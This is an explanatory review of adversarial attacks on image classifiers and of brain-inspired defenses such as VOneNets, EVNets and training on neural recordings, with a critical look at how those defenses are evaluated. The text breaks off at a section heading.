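# Brain-inspired architectures and brain-data training as defenses against adversarial attacks

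## Adversarial attacks, the early visual system and how defenses are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical case, in which a neural network confidently labels a picture of a chihuahua as a microwave after a change too faint for a person to see.

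Human vision seems far less vulnerable to such changes, which has led some researchers to borrow from biology. Some build features of the visual system into a network, such as a simulated visual cortex, the uneven sampling of the retina, neural noise, inhibition, feedback or spikes. Others record brain activity while an animal looks at pictures, then train a network both to match the recordings and to label the pictures. Both groups report that attackers fool their networks less often. The strength of this evidence depends on the attack used in the test, especially how large a change it allowed and whether the attacker had adapted it to the defense.

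### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is the simplest kind that an attacker can fool. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel value by at most ε. To lower the total, the attacker subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Every change lowers the total, so it falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write this as ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

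A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, which networks usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01, so their absolute values sum to about 1,505, and an image scores a comfortable +3 for "cat". Ordinary digital images have 256 brightness levels, so one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Moving every value one step in the worst direction lowers the score by 1,505/255, or about 5.9, to −2.9, and the answer becomes "dog". A smaller change would be enough. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the change that exactly reverses a linear score. Half of that change brings the score to zero, which here means moving each value by 3/1,505, or about half of one brightness step.

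Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. With random signs the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the example is 0.015 instead of 5.9, nearly 400 times less. For the same reason, training with random noise gave little protection when Goodfellow's group tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits. Training with random noise on the pixels lowered that only to 86.2%, whereas training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

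The same paper also tests a linear model on real data. The model, which separates 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of those attacked at ε = 0.25. That is a large change, about 64 brightness steps, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. An ε value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset.

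Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow's group argued that their usual building blocks behave linearly enough for many small aligned changes to add up, and proposed a one-step attack on that basis. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss (the network's error score) with respect to the pixels, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each one, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack works well, but the explanation is less certain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found marked non-linearity along it, more than in random directions. The paper takes this as falsifying the linear explanation. It does rule out a literal reading, but small aligned changes can still add up as long as the gradient points roughly the right way for a short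 distance. An attacker who computes the gradient once and takes a full-sized step, however, relies on outdated directions for much of the way, which is a good reason to take several small steps instead, recomputing the gradient each time.

### What a budget of 8/255 means

Every test of a defense fixes a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An L∞ budget limits the change to each input value, so the attacker can change every value by the full amount at once. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to all of them.

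*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, set the budgets that most of the field uses. They are 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in L∞ on ImageNet, a much larger set of bigger photographs. Studies of brain-inspired defenses often use far smaller budgets. For example, *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs, a standard design for image recognition) on ImageNet at 1/1020 and 1/255.

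| L∞ budget | Share of the full brightness range | Where a pixel value of 128 may go | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 0.1% | 127.75 to 128.25 | Dapello and colleagues, weaker attack |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 127 to 129 | Dapello and colleagues, stronger attack |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 124 to 132 | Croce and colleagues, ImageNet |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 120 to 136 | Croce and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |

The change in the top row is a quarter of a brightness step. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the altered picture would round the change away. Only an attacker who can feed decimal values directly into the network can use it. The L2 budgets in the same study, 0.15 and 0.6, are comparably small. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, they come to about 0.1 and 0.4 of a step per value.

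Dapello's group used such small perturbations because they wanted attacks that would separate ordinary networks from one another, and at 1/255 the accuracy of those networks had already fallen nearly to chance. That is a sensible way to rank weak models, but it doesn't show how a defense would perform at 4/255, the size the leaderboard uses.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), on the other hand, argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors can spot nearly all the altered images. However, that result is for attacks that aren't designed to evade a detector. Even if 8/255 is too strong, there are many sizes to test between it and a quarter of 1/255.

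### PGD and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, researchers would count the images that no permitted change can make the network misclassify, but Croce and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the ideal count, and a better attack could lower it.

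In a white-box attack the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at the image, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, θ the weights, y the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, and the attacker raises the value if its entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative. Proj moves any value outside the budget back to the edge. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a value of 128 whose gradient stays positive rises to 129, 130, 131 and 132, then stays at 132 while the attacker keeps adjusting the rest of the image.

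Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked whether this search tends to get stuck in poor places. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different spots but at very similar losses, and the team conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. They then used PGD for defense. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

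min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ ranges over every change within the budget and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, a program attacks each batch of images with PGD, using the network's current weights, and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. Mineault and colleagues still rank adversarial training, combined with very large amounts of additional training data, as the most successful defense, although it costs a good deal of computation and some clean accuracy.

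### AutoAttack

PGD can fail without any outward sign. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to PGD's fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, though the network may be as easy to fool as before. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's answers.

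Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that divides one gap between class scores by another, so that inflating all the scores has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error.
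- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps the ones that help.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety of attacks matters because, for one CIFAR-10 network, the first attack in the suite left accuracy at 89.48% and the second reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein propose the suite as a minimal test for any new defense and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

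RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack, but it excludes models that have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimization loop while classifying, because its organizers had no standard test they trusted for them. These rules exclude spiking networks, noisy networks and some networks with feedback. Much of the brain-inspired work is therefore missing from the field's main leaderboard, and its evaluation depends on whichever attacks its own designers chose to run.

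### When the gradient misleads the attacker

The worry behind those rules has a name, gradient obfuscation. It is a property of a defense that makes gradients useless to the attacker while adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, who found it in seven of nine defenses from a single conference, distinguish three kinds:

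- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because some step in the network is not differentiable. Rounding is an example: a tiny change to the input leaves the rounded value where it was, so the gradient is zero.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from randomness inside the network or in how it prepares its input. Each computation gives a different answer, and an attacker who uses only one is following noise.
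- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations, typically a loop that feeds its output back in many times. The gradient shrinks toward nothing or blows up on the way back through the loop.

The same paper lists checks for evaluators. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step one. An attacker without access to the gradients should not do better than one who has it, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that PGD missed. Allowing larger changes to the input should make the attack succeed more often, and with no limit on the change it should succeed every time. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably broken and the robustness figure is too high.

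When a step in the network, such as rounding, has no usable derivative, the standard countermeasure is to run the network forward unchanged but replace that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a filter that returns nearly the image it received, the substitute can be as simple as "output equals input". The approximation makes each attack step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. BPDA can also help with long loops, because the attacker can replace the whole loop with a simple approximation.

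Against randomness the attacker averages. Expectation over transformation (EOT) computes the gradient many times at the same point, with fresh random draws, and follows the mean:

∇ₓ E[ f(x) ] ≈ (1/k) · ( ∇ₓ f₁(x) + … + ∇ₓ fₖ(x) )

where f₁ to fₖ are k runs of the same randomized network. With independent draws, the random part of the average shrinks with the square root of k, so ten draws cut it roughly threefold and a hundred cut it tenfold. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented the method for a different purpose, to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle. They printed a toy turtle in 3D, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

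Both tools require someone to choose the smooth substitute, the number of draws and the loss to suit the defense. An attack designed this way, with full knowledge of its target, is called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defenses, most of which had already faced some adaptive test. They conclude that the process cannot be automated. A good AutoAttack score is therefore only a starting point for testing a defense.

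### The parts of the visual system that researchers copy

Vision begins in the retina, which samples the scene unevenly. Resolution is high at the fovea, the small central patch a person uses to look directly at something, and falls off toward the edges of vision. The retina's signals travel through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the brain.

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that many V1 neurons respond to edges and bars at a particular orientation. A *simple cell* responds to an edge at one orientation in one place. Modelers describe it with a Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades toward its rim, and they set the filter's negative outputs to zero. A *complex cell* also prefers one orientation but tolerates small shifts in position. The usual model takes two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter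 of a cycle apart, squares both outputs and adds them, so the sum changes little as an edge moves across them.

Signals pass from V1 through several more areas to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* describes a progression from V1 neurons that respond to oriented line segments to neurons near the end of this pathway that respond to whole objects or faces, with some tolerance for changes in position, size and orientation. Researchers who train networks on brain data mostly use recordings from neurons in V1 or IT.

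Many neurons also suppress their neighbors, so a neuron's response depends on what surrounds its own patch of the image. Some V1 cells, for instance, fire less as a bar grows longer. Later areas send feedback to earlier ones, and the cortex can revise its first response to a picture. The retina, however, receives no feedback from the cortex.

A neuron's output is a train of spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses, and the train differs each time the same picture appears. In awake monkeys, the variance of the spike count is roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson process. Dapello and colleagues set the average response in their model of V1 to 0.324 spikes per 25 milliseconds, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.57, larger than the mean.

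Three of these features correspond closely to the three kinds of gradient obfuscation. Noise makes gradients stochastic. A spike is a jump from zero to one, with a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so researchers who train or attack spiking networks have to use a surrogate gradient, a smooth stand-in much like the one in BPDA. Feedback that runs for many cycles can make gradients vanish or explode. These features may still protect a network, but a careless attack will make them look protective even if they aren't. The comparison with people has a similar gap, because nobody can compute the gradient of a human visual cortex to run PGD on it.

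### Four views of the evidence

Researchers can read the evidence in four ways. Dapello and colleagues hold that the copied structure itself helps. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) similarly reports gains against various attacks from putting a fixed model of the retina's photoreceptor network in front of ordinary classifiers. A second view is that brain recordings help because they carry information about robust vision that labels alone do not. Mineault and colleagues cite a network that gained 20.9 percentage points under a quarter-step attack after its designers also trained it to match 188 neurons in monkey IT, though they add that most such studies compare their networks with undefended ones rather than adversarially trained ones. Third, skeptics suspect that the gains mostly reflect weak attacks, with small budgets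 or unrepaired gradients, and the record that Tramèr and colleagues compiled gives them reason to. A fourth view is that the gains are real, but that anything that makes a network smoother, or more reliant on the coarse structure of an image, would work as well, whether or not it came from a brain.

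## The view that copying early visual cortex makes networks robust

An ordinary image classifier learns its first filters from labeled photographs. Training keeps whatever helps separate the classes, including filters for fine patterns that people ignore but an attacker can exploit. Dapello and colleagues therefore replaced the trained first stage with a fixed one built from measurements of the primary visual cortex (V1) in monkeys. They chose V1 because, among 30 existing networks, those whose internal activity best predicted V1 recordings also tended to be the hardest to fool with tiny perturbations.

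They named the simulated cortex the VOneBlock, and a network that begins with one is a VOneNet. The rest of the network is a standard CNN, trained on ordinary labeled images without adversarial examples. Avoiding adversarial training was a large part of the appeal for them, because such training takes extra computation, lowers accuracy on clean images, and protects best against the kind of attack it uses. A better first stage adds no training computation, and they expected it to help against many kinds of image damage at once.

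### Inside the VOneBlock

The block begins with Gabor filters, the striped patches that modelers use to describe V1 cells. Each filter follows the equation

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) · exp( −½ (x′²/σ₁² + y′²/σ₂²) ) · cos( 2πf x′ + φ )

where x′ and y′ are the image coordinates turned to run across and along the stripes:

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ, y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential fades them out toward the edge. The angle θ sets their orientation, the frequency f sets the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and the phase φ sets whether the center falls on a light stripe, a dark one or something in between. The widths σ₁ and σ₂ equal n₁/f and n₂/f, so n₁ and n₂ give the size of the patch in stripe cycles. The team treated a 224-pixel image as 8 degrees wide, or 28 pixels per degree. A filter with f = 2 therefore has one cycle every 14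 pixels, and n₁ = 0.5 gives it a standard deviation of 7 pixels across the stripes.

Dapello's team drew these numbers at random from published surveys of monkey V1, using one survey for orientation, one for frequency and one for the two widths together. They drew only the phase from a uniform distribution. The resulting filters differ by more than a factor of ten in size and frequency, and they need a window of 25 by 25 pixels. The learned filters in the first layer of ResNet50, the standard network in most of these experiments, need only 7 by 7.

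The block has 512 channels, each with its own Gabor parameters and each reading only one of the three color channels. It applies them at every fourth pixel, on a grid of 56 by 56 positions, which makes about 1.6 million simulated neurons. Half of the channels act as simple cells and half as complex cells:

simple: R = max(0, s)

complex: R = √( (c₁² + c₂²) / 2 )

Here s is the output of a simple cell's one Gabor filter, and c₁ and c₂ are the outputs of a complex cell's pair.

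Then comes the noise. The block rescales its responses so that their averages match the spike counts of real V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, and replaces each response R by

R + √R · z

where z is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the result equals R, as it would for Poisson spikes. True Poisson counts are whole numbers and would shatter the gradient, so the team chose this smooth version, which an attacker can differentiate. The noise stays on during both training and use.

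A trained layer then compresses the 512 channels to the 64 that the rest of ResNet50 takes as input. Training changes only this layer and those after it, and the Gabor filters stay fixed. The group built VOneNets in the same way from AlexNet, an older and shallower network, and from CORnet-S, whose stages correspond to areas of the visual cortex.

### How VOneNets held up under attack

Dapello and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the network, including the VOneBlock, and ran PGD for 64 steps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a weaker and a stronger attack under each of three norms: L∞ (1/1020 and 1/255), L2, and L1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. To handle the noise, they used EOT with ten gradients per step. They ran the same attacks on a plain ResNet50 and on two ResNet50s with special training. The corruption test covers 15 kinds of natural damage, such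 as blur, fog and sensor noise, at five levels each.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average over six white-box attacks | Average over common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet50 with a VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| ResNet50, trained on optimized noise and restyled images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

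The VOneBlock tripled accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by about four points. All three base networks improved, so the effect isn't specific to ResNet50. The networks with special training each did well on the kind of damage they had trained for, but gained little or lost accuracy on the other. The VOneNet had the highest average across the attack and corruption columns, at 45.6% against 42.3% for the adversarially trained network. The authors base their claim that it outperforms the best defenses of the time on this average.

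That comparison favors the VOneNet, though. The adversarially trained network was trained to withstand L∞ changes of 4/255, four times the largest L∞ budget in the test. This training partly explains its low clean accuracy, and the test attacks were too weak to require that much protection. Its accuracy dropped 10 points between clean and attacked images, while the VOneNet's dropped more than 20. The VOneNet's gain on corrupted images was also small, at 1.2 points over the plain ResNet50, and its accuracy fell on several corruption types, including fog and low contrast.

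Dapello's team also tried to break their own defense. Their standard attack, with perturbations of up to 1/255, left the VOneNet with about 30% accuracy. They then used a subset of 500 images to test different step sizes and numbers of gradients averaged per step. Larger steps and 128 gradients per step lowered accuracy to 26%, compared with 0.8% for ResNet50. Running up to 1,000 steps lowered it by only another half a point, and using five to ten random restarts with the best settings did not strengthen the attack. The sampling error with 500 images is about two points, too small to explain the 25-point gap between the networks.

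The team cross-checked the PGD results with a boundary attack, which starts from an altered image that the network already gets wrong and moves along the border between right and wrong answers, looking for the point nearest the original. Noise makes that border shift from one pass to the next, so the team switched it off. The network's accuracy was then nearly identical under the two attacks, which is good evidence that the gradients of the noise-free network are sound. It is weaker evidence about the noisy network, where the extra controls were all variants of PGD.

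The VOneNet kept 36% accuracy at 1/255 against ordinary PGD, which used a single gradient per step. That was ten points more than it kept against the best attack, which averaged gradients. Testing only with ordinary PGD would have noticeably overstated the defense, though most of the gain remained under the stronger attack.

The protection at 1/255 looks real but doesn't extend to much larger perturbations. The group estimates that a VOneNet withstands perturbations about four times larger than ResNet50 does before falling to the same accuracy. ResNet50 is close to chance at 1/255, and the VOneNet reaches that point at 4/255, which is RobustBench's standard budget for ImageNet. With still larger perturbations, its accuracy drops to zero. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) retested the VOneBlock on a small CNN at 8/255 and found that some genuine robustness remained,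 but far less than adversarial training gave.

### Which parts of the block do the work

The team also removed one component at a time, retrained the network and attacked it again. Average white-box accuracy fell by 4.5 points without complex cells, 3.8 without the filters for fine stripes, 2.0 without simple cells and 1.6 without the filters for broad stripes. The extra channels can't explain the benefit, because versions of the block with only 64 or 128 channels did better under attack than the full 512-channel version.

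Removing the noise lowered the score by 30.6 points, which left the network only about four points above a plain ResNet50. The authors argue that noise alone doesn't explain their result either, since adding it to the first stage of an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of the total improvement on attacks and corruptions combined. They conclude that the filters and the noise reinforce each other. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that plain Gaussian noise in the same place works almost as well, so the noise doesn't need to be especially lifelike.

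The other result that fits the view poorly came from a version in which the team ignored the physiological surveys and drew the Gabor parameters evenly from the same ranges. Its white-box average rose by 0.4 points, well within the variation between training runs. A VOneNet under attack therefore seems to benefit from having Gabor filters of many sizes, but this test doesn't show a benefit from the particular mixture found in a monkey.

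### V1 variants and common corruptions

Tiago Marques, joint first author of the VOneNet paper, also co-wrote the four main follow-ups described here. Three of them tested only common corruptions, not adversarial attacks, and used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures.

In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) trained eight VOneNets with different front ends. One was the standard model. The others had no noise, weaker noise, only simple cells, only complex cells, or filters from a single frequency band (low, middle or high). Every variant beat the plain network, a ResNet18, on at least one category of corruption, but none beat it on all four. The team then averaged the eight models' class scores. This ensemble matched ResNet18 on clean images, and its accuracy on corrupted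 images was 38% higher in relative terms.

Ensembles usually beat their members, so the team also built one from eight copies of the standard VOneNet and another from eight copies of ResNet18, each copy starting from different random weights. Both did worse than the mixed ensemble, which suggests that the variety of front ends also helped. But the mixed ensemble has to run eight networks on every image, so the team trained a single noise-free VOneNet to imitate it. That network kept about a third of the gain, a 13% improvement over ResNet18. The same training did little for a plain ResNet18 or a VOneNet with noise.

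Two years later, in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) removed the noise stage and compared a mixture of filters drawn from the V1 surveys with one drawn evenly. On corrupted images, the V1 mixture made the network 7.9% more accurate than ResNet18, in relative terms. The even mixture was worse than the V1 mixture on all 15 types of corruption and 8.7% worse overall, which puts it at about the level of ResNet18 or slightly below.

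To find out why, they measured the influence of each group of similar filters by multiplying its number of channels, its average response, and the average weight the next layer gave it. In the network with evenly drawn filters, very small filters with very fine stripes had an outsized influence because they were numerous and responded strongly. Real V1 has almost none of these filters. Filters of the same kind received similar weights in both networks, so the difference came from the mix of filters rather than from how later layers weighted them.

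This is a careful result, but "Necessary" in its title applies only to corruptions. In the original VOneNet tests, the even mixture was no easier to attack. Other parts of the block also affect attacks and corruptions differently. Complex cells helped against attacks, but Baidya and colleagues found that they made networks more vulnerable to corruptions. In the original experiments, removing the noise drastically reduced accuracy under attack but slightly improved it on corrupted images. Better accuracy on blur and fog is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

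### Adding the retina and thalamus

The VOneBlock applies its V1 filters directly to the pixels and skips the processing in the retina and thalamus. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) presents a new block that is a first model of this earlier processing. In front of ResNet18, the new block improved accuracy on corrupted images by roughly 12%, the VOneBlock alone by about 10%, and the two in sequence by about 18%, all relative to the plain network. In front of VGG16, another common CNN, the VOneBlock alone improved accuracy by under 3% and the two in sequence by about 21%. This study also tested only corruptions.

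A fuller version did face attacks. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, moved to full ImageNet and called their networks EVNets, for Early Vision Networks. The added block has four stages:

- *Light adaptation* subtracts the average brightness of the picture from every pixel and divides by that average. Doubling the brightness of the whole picture then changes nothing.
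- *Center-surround filters* respond to light in a small central spot and subtract light from the area around it. Each is a narrow bell curve minus a weaker, wider one: exp(−r²/a²) − k · exp(−r²/b²), where r is the distance from the center, a and b are the two radii and k is the relative strength of the surround.
- *Contrast normalization* divides each response by a measure of the contrast nearby, so strong patterns don't drown out weak ones.
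- *Noise* comes last, and the designers scaled it so that the total variability after the V1 stage still matches real V1 neurons.

Two kinds of cell run in parallel. P cells have small centers and compare colors, while M cells are larger and are insensitive to color. An automatic search tuned the block until its responses to moving stripes matched six properties physiologists have measured in the thalamus, such as the size of the center and the strength of suppression from the surround.

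Piper's team repeated the 64-step PGD attack, again averaging ten gradients, and extended it to larger budgets. Raising the number of gradients to 64 made little further difference. For L∞ attacks the accuracies were:

| Network | Clean | 1/1020 | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| With the VOneBlock | 72.9% | 62.6% | 30.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
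| With both blocks (EVNet) | 70.4% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The VOneBlock row supports the fourfold estimate. At each of the two middle budgets, the network scores slightly better than ResNet50 does at a quarter of that budget. The extra block adds eight points at 1/255 but almost nothing at 4/255, the budget that matters most for comparison with other defenses, where a score of 3% means the network has little protection.

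Over twelve attacks under three norms, the EVNet averaged 28.3%, not far behind the 31.3% of an adversarially trained ResNet50, but about 95% of the EVNet's total came from the six weakest attacks. Its designers also combined the front end with PRIME, a training method that alters images in many random ways. PRIME alone raised a plain ResNet50's average under attack from 8.3% to 14.3%, and adding the EVNet front end raised it to 30.7%. The combination also beat adversarial training on an overall score that includes corruptions and drawings. The designers did not report results for an EVNet with adversarial training, although Dapello and colleagues had suggested five years earlier that the benefits of the two kinds of defense could add up. That experiment would be better evidence of the front end's value at 4/255 than these averages.

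Results from removing parts of the EVNet are hard to reconcile with the idea that closer copying makes networks more robust. Piper's team ran these tests with only the six weaker attacks, on which the full EVNet averaged 53.8% accuracy. Removing the whole VOneBlock lowered this average by just two points and raised accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Removing light adaptation raised accuracy under attack to 55.1%. M cells and contrast normalization had done the most to make the network's responses resemble those of real V1 neurons, but removing either one made no real difference to robustness. When the team removed the new block's noise and strengthened the V1 noise to compensate, accuracy at 1/255 fell from 38.8% to 28.2%, slightly below that of the network with the VOneBlock alone. The new block's benefit under attack therefore seems to depend on injecting noise earlier in the network,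 and much less on the block's other parts.

*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) uses video to examine how a front end affects the trained layers behind it. As a clip plays, the activity in each layer traces a path, and a popular hypothesis holds that the visual system straightens such paths, which would make the next moment easier to predict. A VOneNet with a CORnet behind it matches this pattern in its early layers, but the path becomes more curved again in later ones. Adversarial training does straighten the paths, which is puzzling because nothing like it happens in a brain. Straightness isn't the same as robustness, and the paper attributes the effect to the training procedure, not to the robustness it produces. Still, the VOneNet result counts against the hope that a brain-like first stage will make the later layers more brain-like.

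The EVNet front end also worked with other CNNs. At 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 2.0% to 31.1% for EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, and from 0.7% to 19.0% for the small CORnet-Z. Both lost between six and nine points of clean accuracy, more than ResNet50 did. Piper and colleagues suggest that this is because small networks have less spare capacity to adapt to unfamiliar input. They present EVNets as an alternative to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compare every patch with every other, but they tested the front end only with convolutional networks. Their results therefore don't show how much a transformer would gain from a simulated retina and V1, or how much clean accuracy it would lose.

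## The view that brain recordings can teach networks robustness

Researchers only partly understand how the visual cortex works, which limits how well they can copy it. Neural co-training avoids this problem by training a network to match recorded brain activity while it learns to label images. The designers need recordings of the neurons' responses, but they do not need to know how the brain produces them. After training, they can discard the part used for matching, which leaves an ordinary classifier that runs at its usual speed.

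### Why ordinary images might be enough

The label "cat" specifies which answer a network should give, but not which features it should use. Many features predict the label equally well on the training photographs. Some, such as overall shape, still predict it after someone alters the pixels slightly, while others, such as faint texture patterns, do not. Ordinary training does not favor the robust features, but evolution did, because an animal has to recognize things in changing light, at odd angles and through leaves. Supporters of co-training therefore expect visual neurons to respond mainly to robust features. A network that matches those neurons should pick up the same features, even if it is never trained on adversarial examples.

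Recordings also carry far more detail than labels. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, trained networks on the responses of mice to 5,000 pictures. These pictures form about 12.5 million pairs, and the recordings show how similarly the mouse visual cortex responds to the two pictures in each pair. The team also reasoned that an adversarial image and its original look the same to a viewer, so they probably produce similar brain activity, and a network with brain-like features should treat them alike. Because brain data don't target a particular attack, training on them could help defend against several kinds.

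One reason for doubt is that human vision has been tested only against perturbations computed for networks, and neurons may be less robust to perturbations computed for them. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) compared neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques with units in adversarially trained networks, and found them about equally easy to disturb. If that is right, training on recordings of individual IT neurons may add little robustness to a network that has already had adversarial training.

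The recordings also cover only ordinary pictures. A network could match the brain on all 5,000 of them and still respond very differently to an image half a brightness step away from one. Co-training can help against attacks only if networks that fit the recordings also tend to respond stably to images between those pictures, which only experiments can determine.

### Three ways to match brain activity

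All three methods add a matching term to the usual classification loss:

L = L_task + α · L_match

The number α sets how much the brain data count. Training adjusts one set of weights to lower both terms.

Neurons and network units don't correspond one to one, so Li's group compared how the two systems relate pictures to each other. Let rᵢ be the list of all the neurons' responses to picture i, and r̄ the average list over all pictures. The similarity of pictures i and j is

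Sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − r̄) · (rⱼ − r̄) / ( ‖rᵢ − r̄‖ ‖rⱼ − r̄‖ )

This is 1 if both pictures shift the neurons away from their average in the same direction, and −1 if they shift them in opposite directions. The same formula applied to the network's features gives a second set of similarities, and the loss for each pair is

[ arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain) ]²

The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so an error there costs more than an equal error near zero.

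Suppose two neurons fire 7 and 6 spikes for a picture of a cat, 6 and 7 for a fox, and 2 and 2 for a truck. Each neuron averages 5 spikes, so the deviations from those averages are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−3, −3). Suppose also that two units in the network have deviations of (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (−2, −2) for the same pictures.

| Pair | Similarity in the brain | Similarity in the network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
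| Cat and fox | 0.80 | −0.45 | 2.50 |
| Cat and truck | −0.95 | −0.71 | 0.88 |
| Fox and truck | −0.95 | −0.32 | 2.22 |

The average loss is 1.87. The cat and fox contribute the most because the neurons respond to them similarly but the network does not. To lower the loss, training has to bring the network's features for the two animals closer together and move both away from the truck's.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pictures at once. Let K be the table of dot products between the brain's deviations, including each picture with itself, and M the same table for the network. Then

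CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Mᵢⱼ² )

where the sums run over every i and j. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a designer can use 1 − CKA as the loss. For the three pictures, CKA is 334/442, or 0.76. That looks better than the table above because CKA doesn't scale the deviations to equal length. The truck's deviations are long in both systems, so its agreement with itself accounts for 144 of the 334. Li and colleagues note that their own loss is close to CKA as long as the similarities stay away from −1 and 1.

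The third method also trains the network to predict the neurons' responses. The designer adds one output per neuron and penalizes the squared error of each prediction. Li's group consider this a looser constraint because the added layer can rescale and recombine the network's features to predict the neurons well, even if the network still relates pictures to each other very differently from the brain.

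### Cleaning up the recordings

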